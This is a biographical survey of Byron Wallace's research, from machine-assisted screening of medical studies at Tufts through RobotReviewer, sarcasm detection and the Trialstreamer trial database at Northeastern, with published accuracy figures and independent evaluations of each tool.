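# Byron Wallace: a career from evidence-based medicine to language model interpretability

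## Training at Tufts and the problem of screening medical studies, to 2012

Byron C. Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. He works on machine learning, natural language processing (computing with human language) and the uses of both in medicine. Khoury College, the university's school of computer science, describes him as an expert on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and on applying large language models to medical literature and patient records. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text.

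His doctoral work started from a practical problem in medicine. Physicians and policy-makers who want to know whether a treatment works usually rely on a systematic review rather than a single study. A systematic review seeks out all research on one medical question, judges its quality and combines the findings. Much of that research consists of randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign patients to treatments at random so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The whole process of finding, appraising and combining studies is called evidence synthesis.

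Reviewers begin with a protocol that defines which studies are eligible. They then search databases such as PubMed with a deliberately broad query, because missing a study can bias the result. Most of the hits are irrelevant, and somebody has to read every title and abstract to decide which studies may belong in the review, a step called citation screening. *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews* (Wallace, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2010) reports that reviewers usually screen 2,000 to 5,000 citations, read about 200 to 500 of the papers in full, and include a few dozen at most. An experienced reviewer screens about two abstracts a minute, so 5,000 take a full working week without interruption, and difficult topics take several times as long. Reviewers at Tufts screened more than 33,000 for three linked reports on disability in children.

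Screening 5,000 references may take longer than a working week. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* quotes a cost analysis with an estimate of 83 to 125 hours per reviewer, or 1 to 1.5 minutes per reference. Methodological guidance also recommends that two people screen every record independently.

### From Amherst to Tufts Medical Center

Wallace earned a bachelor's degree in computer science, with a minor in philosophy, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2006, and spent that summer as a software engineer at IBM. In 2007 he joined the machine learning group in the computer science department at Tufts University as a research assistant. From 2008 to 2012 he was a research computer scientist at Tufts Medical Center, in its Institute for Clinical Research and Health Policy Studies. He received his doctorate from Tufts in 2012 under Carla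 Brodley, a computer scientist who co-wrote most of his early papers on screening. These dates come from his 2013 curriculum vitae.

In his medical center post, Wallace worked among people who produced systematic reviews. One of them was Thomas Trikalinos, and the two began collaborating in these years, before either moved to Brown University. Trikalinos co-wrote the main screening papers and later sat on Wallace's thesis committee. He also led the project that funded much of the work, which aimed to semi-automate citation screening. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal body, supported the project with a $1.2 million grant that ran from December 2009 to November 2012, and Wallace was a key investigator.

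### The thesis

In his 2012 thesis, *Machine Learning in Health Informatics*, Wallace starts from the observation that off-the-shelf machine learning generally performs poorly on specialist tasks such as screening medical studies. Relevant studies are rare, the people who can recognize them are expensive, and standard training uses only a small part of what they know.

The rarity of relevant studies is an example of class imbalance, in which one category in a data set is much rarer than the other. If a search returns 10,000 abstracts and only 200 are relevant, a model that rejects everything is 98 percent accurate but finds no relevant studies. A second model that passes all 200 relevant abstracts along with 1,000 irrelevant ones is only 90 percent accurate, but it leaves reviewers 1,200 abstracts to read instead of 10,000 and misses no relevant studies. Training methods designed to maximize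 accuracy favor the first model.

Wallace mostly used support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM treats each abstract as a point in a space with one dimension for each word, and finds a flat boundary between the points a person has labeled relevant and those labeled irrelevant. When there are few relevant examples, the boundary tends to lie too close to them, and new relevant abstracts that differ slightly from the known ones fall on the irrelevant side.

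An obvious fix for class imbalance is to weight errors on the rare class more heavily during training. *Class Imbalance, Redux* (Wallace, Small and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the problem in terms of probability and found that such fixes often fail. If a boundary already separates the two classes in the training data without error, heavier weights change nothing because there are no errors to weight. Text is prone to this because it has thousands of distinct words. According to passages from the paper in *Reading Notes*, a 2017 blog summary, reweighting becomes less likely to help as the imbalance grows and more likely to help as the training set grows. SMOTE, a popular technique that generates artificial examples of the rare class, performs much like reweighting.

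As a remedy, Wallace and his co-authors recommend deliberately discarding data. Suppose that in the invented example reviewers have labeled 1,000 abstracts and found 20 relevant. The program randomly draws 20 abstracts from the relevant ones and 20 from the irrelevant ones, with replacement, and trains a classifier on those 40. A single classifier trained this way is erratic because its results depend heavily on which irrelevant abstracts were drawn. The program therefore repeats the process many times and combines the classifiers' predictions, which is called bagging. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, this consistently outperformed the other strategies and varied less from run to run than a single balanced draw. Reweighting was competitive only when the data had few dimensions, whereas the data used to classify abstracts have many.

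Balanced samples do not reduce the number of abstracts a physician must label. To reduce that number, Wallace turned to active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a person should label next. The most common version is uncertainty sampling. The program trains on the few labels it has, picks the unlabeled abstract nearest to its current boundary between relevant and irrelevant abstracts, shows it to the physician, adds the answer and trains again. It picks abstracts near the boundary because labels for those far from it would improve the model little.

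Uncertainty sampling has a weakness in screening that Wallace and colleagues called hasty generalization. The relevant studies for one question may form several clusters, such as one on surgery and one on drugs. If the first relevant examples all come from the surgical cluster, the program keeps refining the boundary around surgery and may never show the reviewer a drug study. Their 2010 algorithm, Patient Active Learning, therefore starts with abstracts drawn at random. It measures how varied the relevant ones are by the average angle between pairs, and switches to uncertainty sampling only when that average stops changing.

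The 2010 method also errs toward inclusion in two other ways. It trains four classifiers for each review, on the title, the abstract, the subject headings and a set of standardized medical terms, and keeps a citation if any of them marks it relevant. It also balances the classes before the final training by deleting the irrelevant examples nearest the boundary, which pushes the boundary away from the relevant ones. This deletion step was based on an observation about how SVMs behave, while the 2011 paper presented a theory and a different remedy based on it.

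### Labels on words, and more than one expert

A physician who marks an abstract as relevant conveys very little about why. For a review of whether beta-blockers cause deaths after a heart attack, any physician could say that "β-blocker" is a strong sign of relevance, "humans" a weak one, and "rats" a sign of irrelevance. A program that sees only labeled abstracts might need many of the rare relevant ones to learn that "humans" is a favorable sign. *Active Learning for Biomedical Citation Screening* (Wallace, 2010), a paper for the data mining conference KDD, used labels on words to guide the choice of abstracts for the expert to label, and extended the method to words that the expert had ranked. The method outperformed existing active learning strategies on three real review data sets.

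Small, Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, built such rankings into the classifier itself. A linear SVM gives every word a weight *w*, positive if the word counts toward relevance and negative if it counts against. In the version for ranked words, training solves the following problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C₁ Σ ξᵢ − C₂ Σ ρ(α,β), where w(α) − w(β) ≥ ρ(α,β)

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SVM. They keep the weights small and penalize each training example *i* by ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short of the margin. The third term, which is new, rewards a gap ρ between the weights of every pair of words in neighboring ranks, where α is the more favorable word. The expert only ranks the words, and the model learns the size of the gaps from the data, within fixed limits on the weights that keep the gaps from growing indefinitely. The constants C₁ and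 C₂ set how much the labeled abstracts and the expert's ranking count.

The group tested this on two past reviews. For one, on proton beam treatment, a clinician had supplied 70 favorable terms in six ranks and 11 unfavorable terms in three. For the other, on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), there were 15 favorable and 7 unfavorable terms. They scored each method by a measure that values recall, the share of relevant abstracts found, twice as much as precision, the share of selected abstracts that are relevant. All the variants with constraints on word weights beat the plain SVM and the earlier methods for using labeled words. The advantage was largest when labeled abstracts were scarcest, which is when it is most useful. However, the terms came from a clinician involved in the review, and a team that cannot yet name the informative terms would presumably gain less.

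Real teams also mix senior physicians with less experienced readers, whose time costs less and whose judgments are less reliable. The thesis extends active learning to several experts working together, and *Who should label what?*, a 2011 conference paper with Kevin Small, Brodley and Trikalinos, addresses how to divide the work among them. Wrongly discarding a study does more harm than wrongly keeping one, so the money saved by giving a hard case to a less experienced reader may not justify the risk of error.

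### How the 2010 tests worked

For the main 2010 study, Wallace and colleagues simulated screening using three reviews that the Tufts team had already carried out. They hid the reviewers' decisions and revealed each one when the program selected that citation. Each run began with one relevant and one irrelevant citation. The program then selected five more at a time, and after every 25 labels the researchers checked how it would classify the rest. They repeated the procedure ten times for each review and averaged the results.

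They measured yield and burden instead of accuracy. Yield is the share of the studies ultimately eligible for the review that the process finds, whether the reviewer sees them during training or the classifier identifies them later. Burden is the share of all citations that a person has to read, including those labeled in training and those the classifier passes on to the reviewer. Manual screening has a yield and burden of 100 percent, and the aim was to lower burden while keeping yield at 100 percent.

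| Review | Citations | Read in full | Included | Reduction in burden at full yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proton beam | 4,751 | 243 | 23 | a little under half |
| COPD | 1,606 | 196 | 104 | about 40% |
| Micronutrients | 4,010 | 258 | 139 | nearly half |

The third row is the strongest evidence because the researchers kept that review, on micronutrients, aside for testing. They had tuned their method on the first two reviews and drawn from them a stopping rule, which was to label half of the citations and trust the classifier with the rest. Both the method and the rule worked on the micronutrients review, though such a rule can never save more than half of the reading. The score in the KDD paper instead used the expert's judgment of how much worse a missed study is than a needless reading.

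The results had improved by 2012, when Wallace reported in his thesis that the methods together could reduce reviewers' workload by more than half without missing any relevant published evidence. Tufts named him its outstanding graduate researcher at the doctoral level that year, and the thesis was runner-up for the 2013 dissertation award of SIGKDD, the Association for Computing Machinery's data mining group.

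A perfect score on past reviews is weaker evidence than it sounds that the method would find every eligible study in a new one. The proton beam review had only 23 eligible studies, and under a binomial model, a method that misses one study in ten on average would still find all 23 about 9 percent of the time. The simulation also assumed that reviewers never wrongly exclude an eligible study during training. A team working on a new review cannot compute its yield, since any missing studies would be among those nobody reads. The team must rely on the stopping rule, which one successful trial does little to support. Wallace and his co-authors acknowledged the need for wider testing and planned a validation on 20 to 30 reviews. The problem remains in newer software. Swab, who ran simulations with the screening program ASReview LAB, notes that it applies no set stopping rule and leaves the decision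 to the team.

Wallace later cast doubt on active learning as a general tool. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that its benefits do not carry over reliably from one model or task to another. Wallace (2020) reported in *Humans-in-the-loop*, lecture slides on the same experiments, that a specific selection strategy beat random sampling in 60.9 percent of cases. The figure fell to 37.5 percent when a different model was trained on the selected data. Researchers have to choose a strategy before they start a project, and the experiments gave little guidance on which to choose. A poor choice matters less in screening, because a study found during training counts as found even if the resulting classifier is mediocre.

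### abstrackr in other hands

The Tufts group built its methods into abstrackr, a free web-based program that researchers elsewhere could test on their own material. Reviewers mark each abstract as relevant, borderline or irrelevant, and can tag words that indicate whether it is relevant. By 2012, teams had used abstrackr in at least 50 systematic reviews.

In *Faster title and abstract screening?* (2015), Rathbone, Hoffmann and Glasziou tested Abstrackr on four completed reviews. In the main analyses, it reduced screening by 9 to 57 percent. It missed one included study in each of two reviews and none in the others. Both missed records had a title but no abstract, so the program had little text to assess. A team could guard against this by reading such records itself. The smallest reduction came in a review of a cancer drug given alongside many kinds of chemotherapy, where relevant and irrelevant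 studies used much the same words.

Results on larger projects were more mixed. In *Technology-assisted title and abstract screening for systematic reviews*, Gates, Johnson and Hartling (2018) tested abstrackr on four, with three runs of each. It would have reduced the screening work by 9.5 to 88.4 percent and discarded 0 to 12.2 percent of the studies finally included. In a diabetes review with some 47,000 records, it would have saved a reader about 44 working days but lost 16, 20 and 25 of the 205 included studies in the three runs. For comparison, Gates and colleagues cited an earlier finding that a single human screener misses 9 percent of relevant records on average, while two who reach consensus miss at most 1 percent.

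These results do not quite contradict the perfect scores of 2010, because the conditions differed. The 2010 rule called for labels on half of the citations. In the diabetes project, abstrackr made its predictions after a person had screened an average of 323 records, or 0.7 percent, and the evaluators stopped there. But more labels do not always reduce the losses. Gates, Guitard and colleagues (2019), in *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews*, let abstrackr discard records in three reviews after 200 labels. The median loss was 5 percent of included studies, and the worst was 28 percent. With 500 labels, the worst loss rose to 41 percent. Two rival programs had median losses of 97 and 70 percent at 200 labels.

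In the same study, when a second person screened every record as usual and abstrackr only reduced the first reviewer's load, the median loss fell to 1 percent and the team still saved about 40 percent of the work. *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening*, a follow-up from 2020, tested a related arrangement on more reviews. That arrangement missed between zero and three studies per review, and the missing studies would not have changed the conclusions about the main outcomes.

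## Brown and Texas, from 2012: software that reads trials, and detecting irony

In 2012 Wallace and four other Tufts researchers moved to Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, and founded its Center for Evidence-based Medicine. Brown announced the move that March. Trikalinos, the center's director, was due that month, and Wallace, the statistician Christopher Schmid and the physician Issa Dahabreh were due in June. The fifth member, Joseph Lau, had written one of the first computer programs for meta-analysis about 20 years earlier. Meta-analysis, the statistical part of a systematic review, combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate.

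The group already had a center at Tufts Medical Center. Trikalinos explained in a Brown University profile later that year, *Thomas Trikalinos*, that being at a university made it easier to work with other disciplines and attract students. In August 2012 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which had funded the screening research at Tufts, made Brown one of about a dozen institutions that could compete for its contracts to review medical evidence.

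Wallace was an assistant professor (research) in the department of health services, policy and practice. He was also affiliated with the Brown Laboratory for Linguistic and Information Processing, a computer science group that works on natural language processing. He soon published on subjects other than citation screening. In 2013 he published a survey of computational research on irony and, with Michael Paul and Mark Dredze, an analysis of what patients complain about in online ratings of doctors.

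### Software for combining results

At Tufts the group had also begun to write software for meta-analysis. Statisticians often publish new methods as code for R, a programming language that many reviewers do not know. OpenMeta-Analyst, which Wallace presented at a 2010 meeting of review organizations, provides a graphical interface to R. The user enters the study results and chooses an analysis, which R then runs. The program is free and open source.

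Ecologists had a similar problem. According to *MetaWin 3*, a paper on a rival program, researchers were still asking for copies of the outdated MetaWin 2 because it was easier to use than the more powerful tools in R. Wallace's 2013 curriculum vitae lists a National Science Foundation grant of about $500,000 to adapt advanced statistical tools for ecology and evolutionary biology. He was principal investigator, and the ecologist Jessica Gurevitch of the State University of New York was co-principal investigator. *OpenMEE* (Wallace, Lajeunesse and colleagues, 2017) described the resulting program, which again combined a graphical interface with R.

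### The move to Texas

In fall 2014 Wallace became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information. In a welcome interview with the school, he gave "interdisciplinarity" as his reason for coming. He said his training and methods came from computer science, but he had always looked for research that crossed disciplines.

He planned to teach applied data mining that fall and hoped to teach health informatics. He and a colleague, Tanya Clement, were also planning a course on language processing for the humanities, built around David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*. In 2012 he had published a paper on using a computer to separate the novel's intertwined narratives. While in Texas, he co-wrote the winning entry in the Health Care Data Analytics Challenge at a 2015 conference of the engineering association IEEE, according to Khoury College.

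### How RobotReviewer works

Once reviewers have chosen the trials for a systematic review, they assess each one's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or conduct could distort its result. If doctors know which treatment the next patient will get, for example, they may steer sicker patients away from the new drug and make it look better than it is. Many reviewers use a checklist from Cochrane, an international non-profit that publishes systematic reviews. They rate six sources of bias as low, high or unclear risk, which takes an experienced reviewer about 20 minutes per trial. Two people normally rate each trial independently.

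Wallace set out to automate the task with Iain Marshall, a physician in the department of primary care and public health sciences at King's College London, and Joël Kuiper of the University Medical Center Groningen. They described and tested their system in *RobotReviewer*, published online in 2015 and in print in 2016.

Training such a system normally requires experts to label articles by hand, and earlier projects on similar tasks had only 100 to 350 labeled documents. The team instead took its labels from ratings that Cochrane reviewers had already published, an approach called distant supervision. Cochrane's database contained 67,894 studies but no unique identifiers for them, so the software searched PubMed several times for each study, using a different part of the citation each time. It accepted a match only if at least two searches returned the same article. It linked 52,454 studies,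 and the team obtained PDFs of 12,808.

The team labeled each PDF with its Cochrane ratings, reduced to two categories, "low" and "high or unclear". Reviewers often justify a rating by quoting the trial report. The software looked for these quotations in the PDF and labeled the matching sentences as relevant and all others as irrelevant. Some of these labels were wrong, because reviewers usually quote only one or two of the sentences that bear on a rating. The team accepted these errors because the method gave them a far larger training set.

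RobotReviewer first uses an SVM, the type of classifier Wallace had used for screening, to pick out the sentences in a new trial's report that seem to bear on each source of bias. A second SVM then rates the whole article and can give a word more weight in one of those sentences than elsewhere. For example, "computer" is a good sign in a sentence about how the trial assigned patients to treatments, but it means little in a sentence about data analysis.

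Both classifiers also pool what they learn about the different sources of bias. In simplified form, the score of an article *x* for source *d* is:

score(x, d) = (w₀ + w_d) · x

Here *x* records which words and word pairs occur, w₀ holds weights common to all sources of bias, and w_d holds adjustments for source *d* alone. The sign of the score determines the rating. Training penalizes large weights, and one shared weight incurs a smaller penalty than the same weight repeated for several sources. The classifier therefore tends to store common patterns in w₀, so examples of one kind of bias help it recognize another.

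The reviewer sees the suggested ratings next to the PDF, with the supporting sentences highlighted. Marshall and colleagues expected this to make most errors easy to spot, so that reviewers would need the full article only when the highlighted text did not justify the rating.

### How accurate it is

Risk of bias is partly a matter of opinion, so the team needed to know how often people agree. They held out trials that more than one Cochrane review had assessed. They used one review's rating as the reference and compared it with RobotReviewer's and a second review's. The first column of figures below shows the agreement you would get by always choosing the more common rating.

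| Source of bias | Constant answer | RobotReviewer | Second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation of the random sequence | 59.3% | 73.9% | 84.8% |
| Concealment of upcoming assignments | 53.7% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 50.4% | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| Blinding of those who assess outcomes | 57.7% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 60.9% | 65.1% | 71.3% |
| Selective reporting of outcomes | 59.9% | 67.6% | 73.0% |
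| Overall | 56.4% | 71.0% | 78.3% |

RobotReviewer trailed the second review by about seven points overall. The gap between it and an independent human reader may be smaller, because the same Cochrane group probably often wrote both reviews of a trial. RobotReviewer did worst on the blinding of outcome assessors, where it barely beat always giving the same answer. Marshall and colleagues suggested that this was because a trial may blind the assessors for one outcome and not for another, but the program gives a single rating per article.

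Twenty experienced reviewers also judged the supporting sentences without knowing their origin. RobotReviewer's top three sentences included a highly relevant one for 60.4 percent of trials, compared with 56.5 percent for the quotations in Cochrane reviews. The difference was not statistically significant. However, RobotReviewer supplied three sentences per trial, while the reviews quoted 1.3 on average. Its top-ranked sentence was highly relevant for only 45 percent of trials.

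In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019), Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, including Marshall and Wallace, tested whether RobotReviewer helps people work faster. The version they tested added a neural network to the SVM and covered only the first four sources of bias, since the last two require calculations or checking the trial's original plan. Forty-one volunteers each assessed four articles, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions and two without. They left 91 percent of the suggested ratings unchanged. With suggestions, the mean time per article fell only 8 percent, from 824 to 755 seconds, but a statistical model that allowed for differences in speed between participants estimated a saving of 25 percent. The model compared times on a logarithmic scale, which reduced the influence of a few very slow assessments.

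An independent team at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health tried RobotReviewer in two reviews in progress. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) reported in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* that six reviewers accepted 83 percent of the program's ratings and 81 percent of one another's. Even after seeing these results, the reviewers did not want to add RobotReviewer to their standard procedure.

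Agreement was lower when people and the program worked separately. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the automatic risk of bias assessment on randomized controlled trials*, compared them on 1,955 trials and found agreement of 63 to 83 percent, depending on the source of bias. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.25 for concealment of assignments to 0.59 for blinding of participants and staff. The volunteers and the Norwegian reviewers had seen the program's ratings before finalizing their own, which probably explains part of the higher agreement in those studies.

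RobotReviewer remained weak at judging the blinding of outcome assessors. The Norwegian reviewers corrected 27 of its ratings, 13 of them on this item, and Tian and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27. *Agreement in risk of bias assessment*, a study of 190 nursing trials, reported a kappa of 0.04, hardly better than chance. These results support using RobotReviewer as an assistant whose ratings a person checks, but give little reason to trust it alone on this item.

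Some uses can tolerate more errors than a systematic review can. In 2016 the medical search engine Trip added automatic bias ratings from RobotReviewer to its results. The team's software also improved Trip's filter for controlled trials, removing more than 200,000 articles that the old filter had wrongly counted as trials, according to Trip Database's *New feature automated assessment of bias* (2016). Other researchers used RobotReviewer to study the quality of medical research as a whole, in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*. No team could rate that many trials by hand, and random errors matter less when results are averaged over thousands of trials. But errors that become more or less common over the decades could still distort a trend.

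Cochrane has since revised its checklist, and researchers now use large language models to apply the new version. One such system, *ROBoto2* (2025), comes with 521 assessments from a review of pediatric trials. Its developers tested four models on these assessments.

### Neural networks for sentences

The later version of RobotReviewer used a convolutional neural network (CNN). In 2014 a simple one-layer CNN had matched or beaten the best existing methods at classifying sentences, but users had to make many design choices with little evidence about which ones mattered. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Ye Zhang, of UT Austin's computer science department, and Wallace tested these choices systematically.

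The network represents each word as a list of numbers, 300 in most of these experiments, which usually come from earlier training on a large amount of text. With one row per word, a sentence becomes a matrix *A*. A filter is a block of weights *w* that covers *h* neighboring words. It slides along the sentence and produces one number at each position *i*:

cᵢ = f(w · A[i : i+h−1] + b)

The constant *b* shifts the result, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. A filter might learn to give high values for phrases like "not worth seeing". The network then keeps only each filter's highest value, a step called max pooling, so the phrase counts wherever it occurs. A final layer converts the values from all the filters into a probability for each category.

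Zhang and Wallace began with the settings from the 2014 work and mostly changed one at a time. They used nine data sets, including film reviews, customer reviews and questions, and repeated the full cycle of training and testing ten times for each setting. The number of words a filter covers had a large effect. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 77.9 percent with one word to 81.7 percent with seven, then fell to 80.9 percent with 30. The best width and the best number of filters differed between data sets, and Zhang and Wallace recommended trying 100 to 600 filters per width. Keeping only each filter's highest value worked better than the other forms of pooling they tested. Standard precautions against overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, made little difference.

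They also ran the original settings 100 times to see how much results vary by chance. Average accuracy differed by up to 1.5 points between runs on the same data. Most earlier papers had reported only an average, so some of the small improvements they announced may have been luck. The advice on settings is now mainly of historical interest, because transformers, the later type of neural network used in today's large language models, have largely replaced such CNNs.

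### Irony and the need for context

One of the nine data sets came from Wallace's work on verbal irony, in which people write something other than what they mean, often the opposite. His screening software and the first RobotReviewer classified texts by their words. That method can't always detect irony, because the same sentence can be sincere or ironic depending on who writes it.

In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent* (2014), Wallace, Choe and colleagues at Brown examined how often people face this limit. Three undergraduates labeled 10,401 sentences from 3,020 comments on the discussion site Reddit. When a comment alone was not enough, they could ask to see the surrounding discussion, the linked web page or the author's earlier comments, and they did so for 30 percent of comments on average. One comment, in a forum for conservatives, praised a long speech by Senator Ted Cruz.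 All three students asked for context, found that the author had repeatedly mocked Cruz, and labeled the comment ironic.

The odds that an annotator had asked for context were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one annotator finally labeled ironic as for other comments. Wallace and colleagues then trained an SVM classifier on words and punctuation. It detected about half of the ironic comments, and fewer than a third of the comments it labeled ironic were. After adjusting for whether a comment was ironic, they found that the classifier's odds of error were about 2.6 times as high when an annotator had requested context.

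The paper's subtitle concludes that computers "probably" need context too. "Probably" is appropriate because some comments may be ambiguous, and so hard for both people and programs. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34. A better model of the words alone did not help much. Zhang and Wallace's CNN averaged 67.1 on the irony data, compared with 66.7 for the best SVM, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

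A more direct test is to give a program the context and see whether it improves. In 2015 Wallace and two Brown colleagues built a model that combined a comment's apparent sentiment with the reddit forum it appeared in and the people or things it mentioned. Praise for Barack Obama, for instance, is more likely to be ironic in a conservative forum than in a progressive one. But the method depended on reddit's division into forums and did not transfer to other sites.

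Amir, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Context with User Embeddings for Sarcasm Detection in Social Media*, replaced the forum with information about the author. Silvio Amir, who later joined Northeastern, was then at the research institute INESC-ID in Lisbon. The model represents each Twitter user as a vector *u*, a list of numbers learned from up to 1,000 of that person's other tweets. For each word *i* that the person used, training compares it with words *l* drawn from everyone's tweets and adds a penalty:

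max(0, 1 − eᵢ·u + eₗ·u)

The vectors eᵢ and eₗ represent the two words. The penalty is zero once the word the person used scores at least one point higher than the other, so people who write alike end up with similar vectors. A CNN processes the tweet, and another layer combines its output with the author's vector, so the model can classify the same words as sarcastic from one author and sincere from another.

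On 11,541 tweets, this model was over two percentage points more accurate than an earlier one that used many hand-designed features of authors and their audiences. The author vectors came only from people's words, but they tended to place users with similar political leanings close together. Amir and colleagues took their labels from hashtags such as #sarcasm, which many sarcastic writers leave out. The other tweets they collected were written after the ones they classified, so a program running at the time could not have used them.

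## Northeastern before large language models: trial databases and tests of explanations

Wallace moved from Texas to Northeastern in 2016. *Meet some of Northeastern's newest faculty for 2016-17* lists him as an assistant professor in the College of Computer and Information Science, now Khoury College. The dean was Carla Brodley, his former doctoral supervisor, who held the post from 2014 to 2021, according to Khoury College. Wallace is now an associate professor, a rank that usually comes with tenure. He holds a chair named after Sy and Laurie Sternberg, according to his homepage.

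In August 2017 he organized the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference at Northeastern, which brought computer scientists together with medical researchers. He told Nicodemo (2017), in *Paging doctor data*, that machine learning might identify patients at high risk of a particular complication, find medically meaningful subgroups of patients and help people understand trends in public health. In his view, a major obstacle was that health data were plentiful but largely unstructured, and therefore hard for programs to process.

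Wallace's CAREER grant, a National Science Foundation award for early-career researchers, was for work on reports of clinical trials. His *Project page NSF CAREER Award 1750978* gives the expected dates as July 2018 to June 2023. The goal was to build models that extract findings from trial reports, including which drugs work. He wanted the models to supply supporting passages, or rationales, because he thought physicians would need them. In the grant abstract, which Grantome reproduces, Wallace proposed using "attentive" neural models to make extraction accurate and transparent. Within a year of the start date, he had co-written a paper questioning whether the usual form of attention makes a model transparent.

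### Teaching models to find the parts of a trial

A well-formed clinical question has four parts, which researchers abbreviate as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. A trial might study people with diabetes (population), give some of them insulin (intervention) and others a placebo (comparator), and measure blood glucose (outcome). A program that could find these parts in every abstract would let a physician search for trials by question instead of by keyword, but there were still few hand-labeled trials to train it on.

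Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018), including Wallace and Marshall, released a set of about 5,000 labeled abstracts called EBM-NLP in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*. They chose trials mainly on cardiovascular disease, cancer and autism. They paid 579 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark the passages describing patients, interventions and outcomes, with at least three people working on each abstract. Interventions and comparators counted as one category. In a second round, workers added finer labels, such as the patients' ages or the number of participants.

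Individual workers were unreliable, so the group combined their labels with a statistical method that estimates how reliable each worker is and accounts for relevant words tending to appear in runs. Two medical students labeled 200 abstracts as a reference. Compared with the students' labels, the combined labels had F1 scores of 0.70 for populations, 0.68 for interventions and 0.59 for outcomes. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The students also disagreed with each other on some labels, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.71.

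The best of the group's first models, a neural network that labels each word in turn, scored 0.71, 0.65 and 0.63 on the same three categories, about as well as the crowd labels it had learned from. The finer labels were much harder to predict, with a best F1 of 0.57 for interventions and 0.31 for populations.

### Asking whether a treatment worked

*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) introduced Evidence Inference, a data set for moving from finding a drug's name to determining whether the drug helped. The program receives a full article and a prompt naming an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. It must answer whether the intervention significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference.

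The answer depends on the prompt as well as the article. In one trial, the drug infliximab made no significant difference to menstrual pain compared with a placebo, but patients given it took significantly more painkillers. Two-thirds of the articles had prompts with different answers. Programs also need the full text, because the abstract contained the supporting passage only 40.5 percent of the time.

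Lehman, Wallace and their co-authors hired 16 doctors. Ten wrote prompts with answers, three answered the prompts independently, and three checked the results. In a pilot, agreement among three doctors was only 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.84 when they reconsidered the same prompts after feedback, and was 0.75 on new prompts. The finished data set had 10,137 prompts on 2,419 articles.

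The best model reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers gave a model the passages that the doctors had marked, the score rose to 0.74, so the main difficulty was finding the evidence in articles that averaged about 4,200 words. A model that received the prompt without the article scored 0.47, probably because some kinds of treatment tend to produce significant results more often than others.

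The best model used attention, which assigns a weight to each word in the article. Lehman and colleagues had first trained those weights directly on the passages the doctors had marked, yet less than 14 percent of the total weight fell on the evidence. The weights became worse at identifying evidence once training switched to the final task. Attention improved the answers, but the words with high weights were often not the ones a doctor would cite.

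DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence Inference 2.0*, later enlarged the data set by 25 percent and provided stronger models.

### Trialstreamer

Wallace and Marshall, his partner on RobotReviewer, combined several of these tools into a public database, described in *Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020). The software monitors PubMed and the World Health Organization's international collection of trial registrations. A group of classifiers, trained on 280,000 abstracts that volunteers had labeled for Cochrane, picks out randomized trials, and another classifier removes studies of animals or plants.

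For each remaining article, the software extracts the number of participants and a sentence on the main findings. The EBM-NLP model marks the PICO passages, and a set of rules matches them to standard medical terms, so that a search can find trials that use different words for the same disease. Another model estimates the overall risk of bias from the abstract. The process usually finishes less than an hour after publication.

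A physician who wants to know whether anticholinesterase drugs help people with vascular dementia can enter the population and the intervention separately. In 2020 this search returned 30 articles. The physician could then sort the results to put the largest trials with the lowest estimated risk of bias first. The top result was a report of two trials with 1,219 participants.

Marshall and colleagues reported these results for the components:

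| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize randomized trials that PubMed staff had indexed | 97% | 52% |
| Recognize randomized trials not yet indexed | 94% | 50% |
| Recognize studies in humans | 100% | 100% |
| Extract the number of participants | 79% | 88% |
| Assign standard terms for the population | 73% | 28% |
| Assign standard terms for the interventions | 78% | 52% |
| Assign standard terms for the outcomes | 64% | 25% |
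| Identify trials at low risk of bias | 46% | 44% |

Precision was low partly because the reference labels typically named only the most important concept in a study, so "placebo" counted as an error even when a trial had used one. A doctor who had not helped to build the system rechecked 100 abstracts and put precision at 79 percent for populations and 84 percent for interventions. Outcomes were not rechecked.

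By June 2020 the database contained 673,191 articles that the software had classified as randomized trials. In testing, about half of the articles it accepted were not randomized trials according to the reference labels. If that rate held across PubMed, about half the database would be other kinds of studies. However, only 56 percent of the articles that PubMed's staff had manually tagged as trials counted as trials in the same test, so the reference labels may have been unusually strict. The software had a clearer advantage in speed, finding 22,363 trials for the first five months of 2020, while PubMed's staff had so far tagged 1,319.

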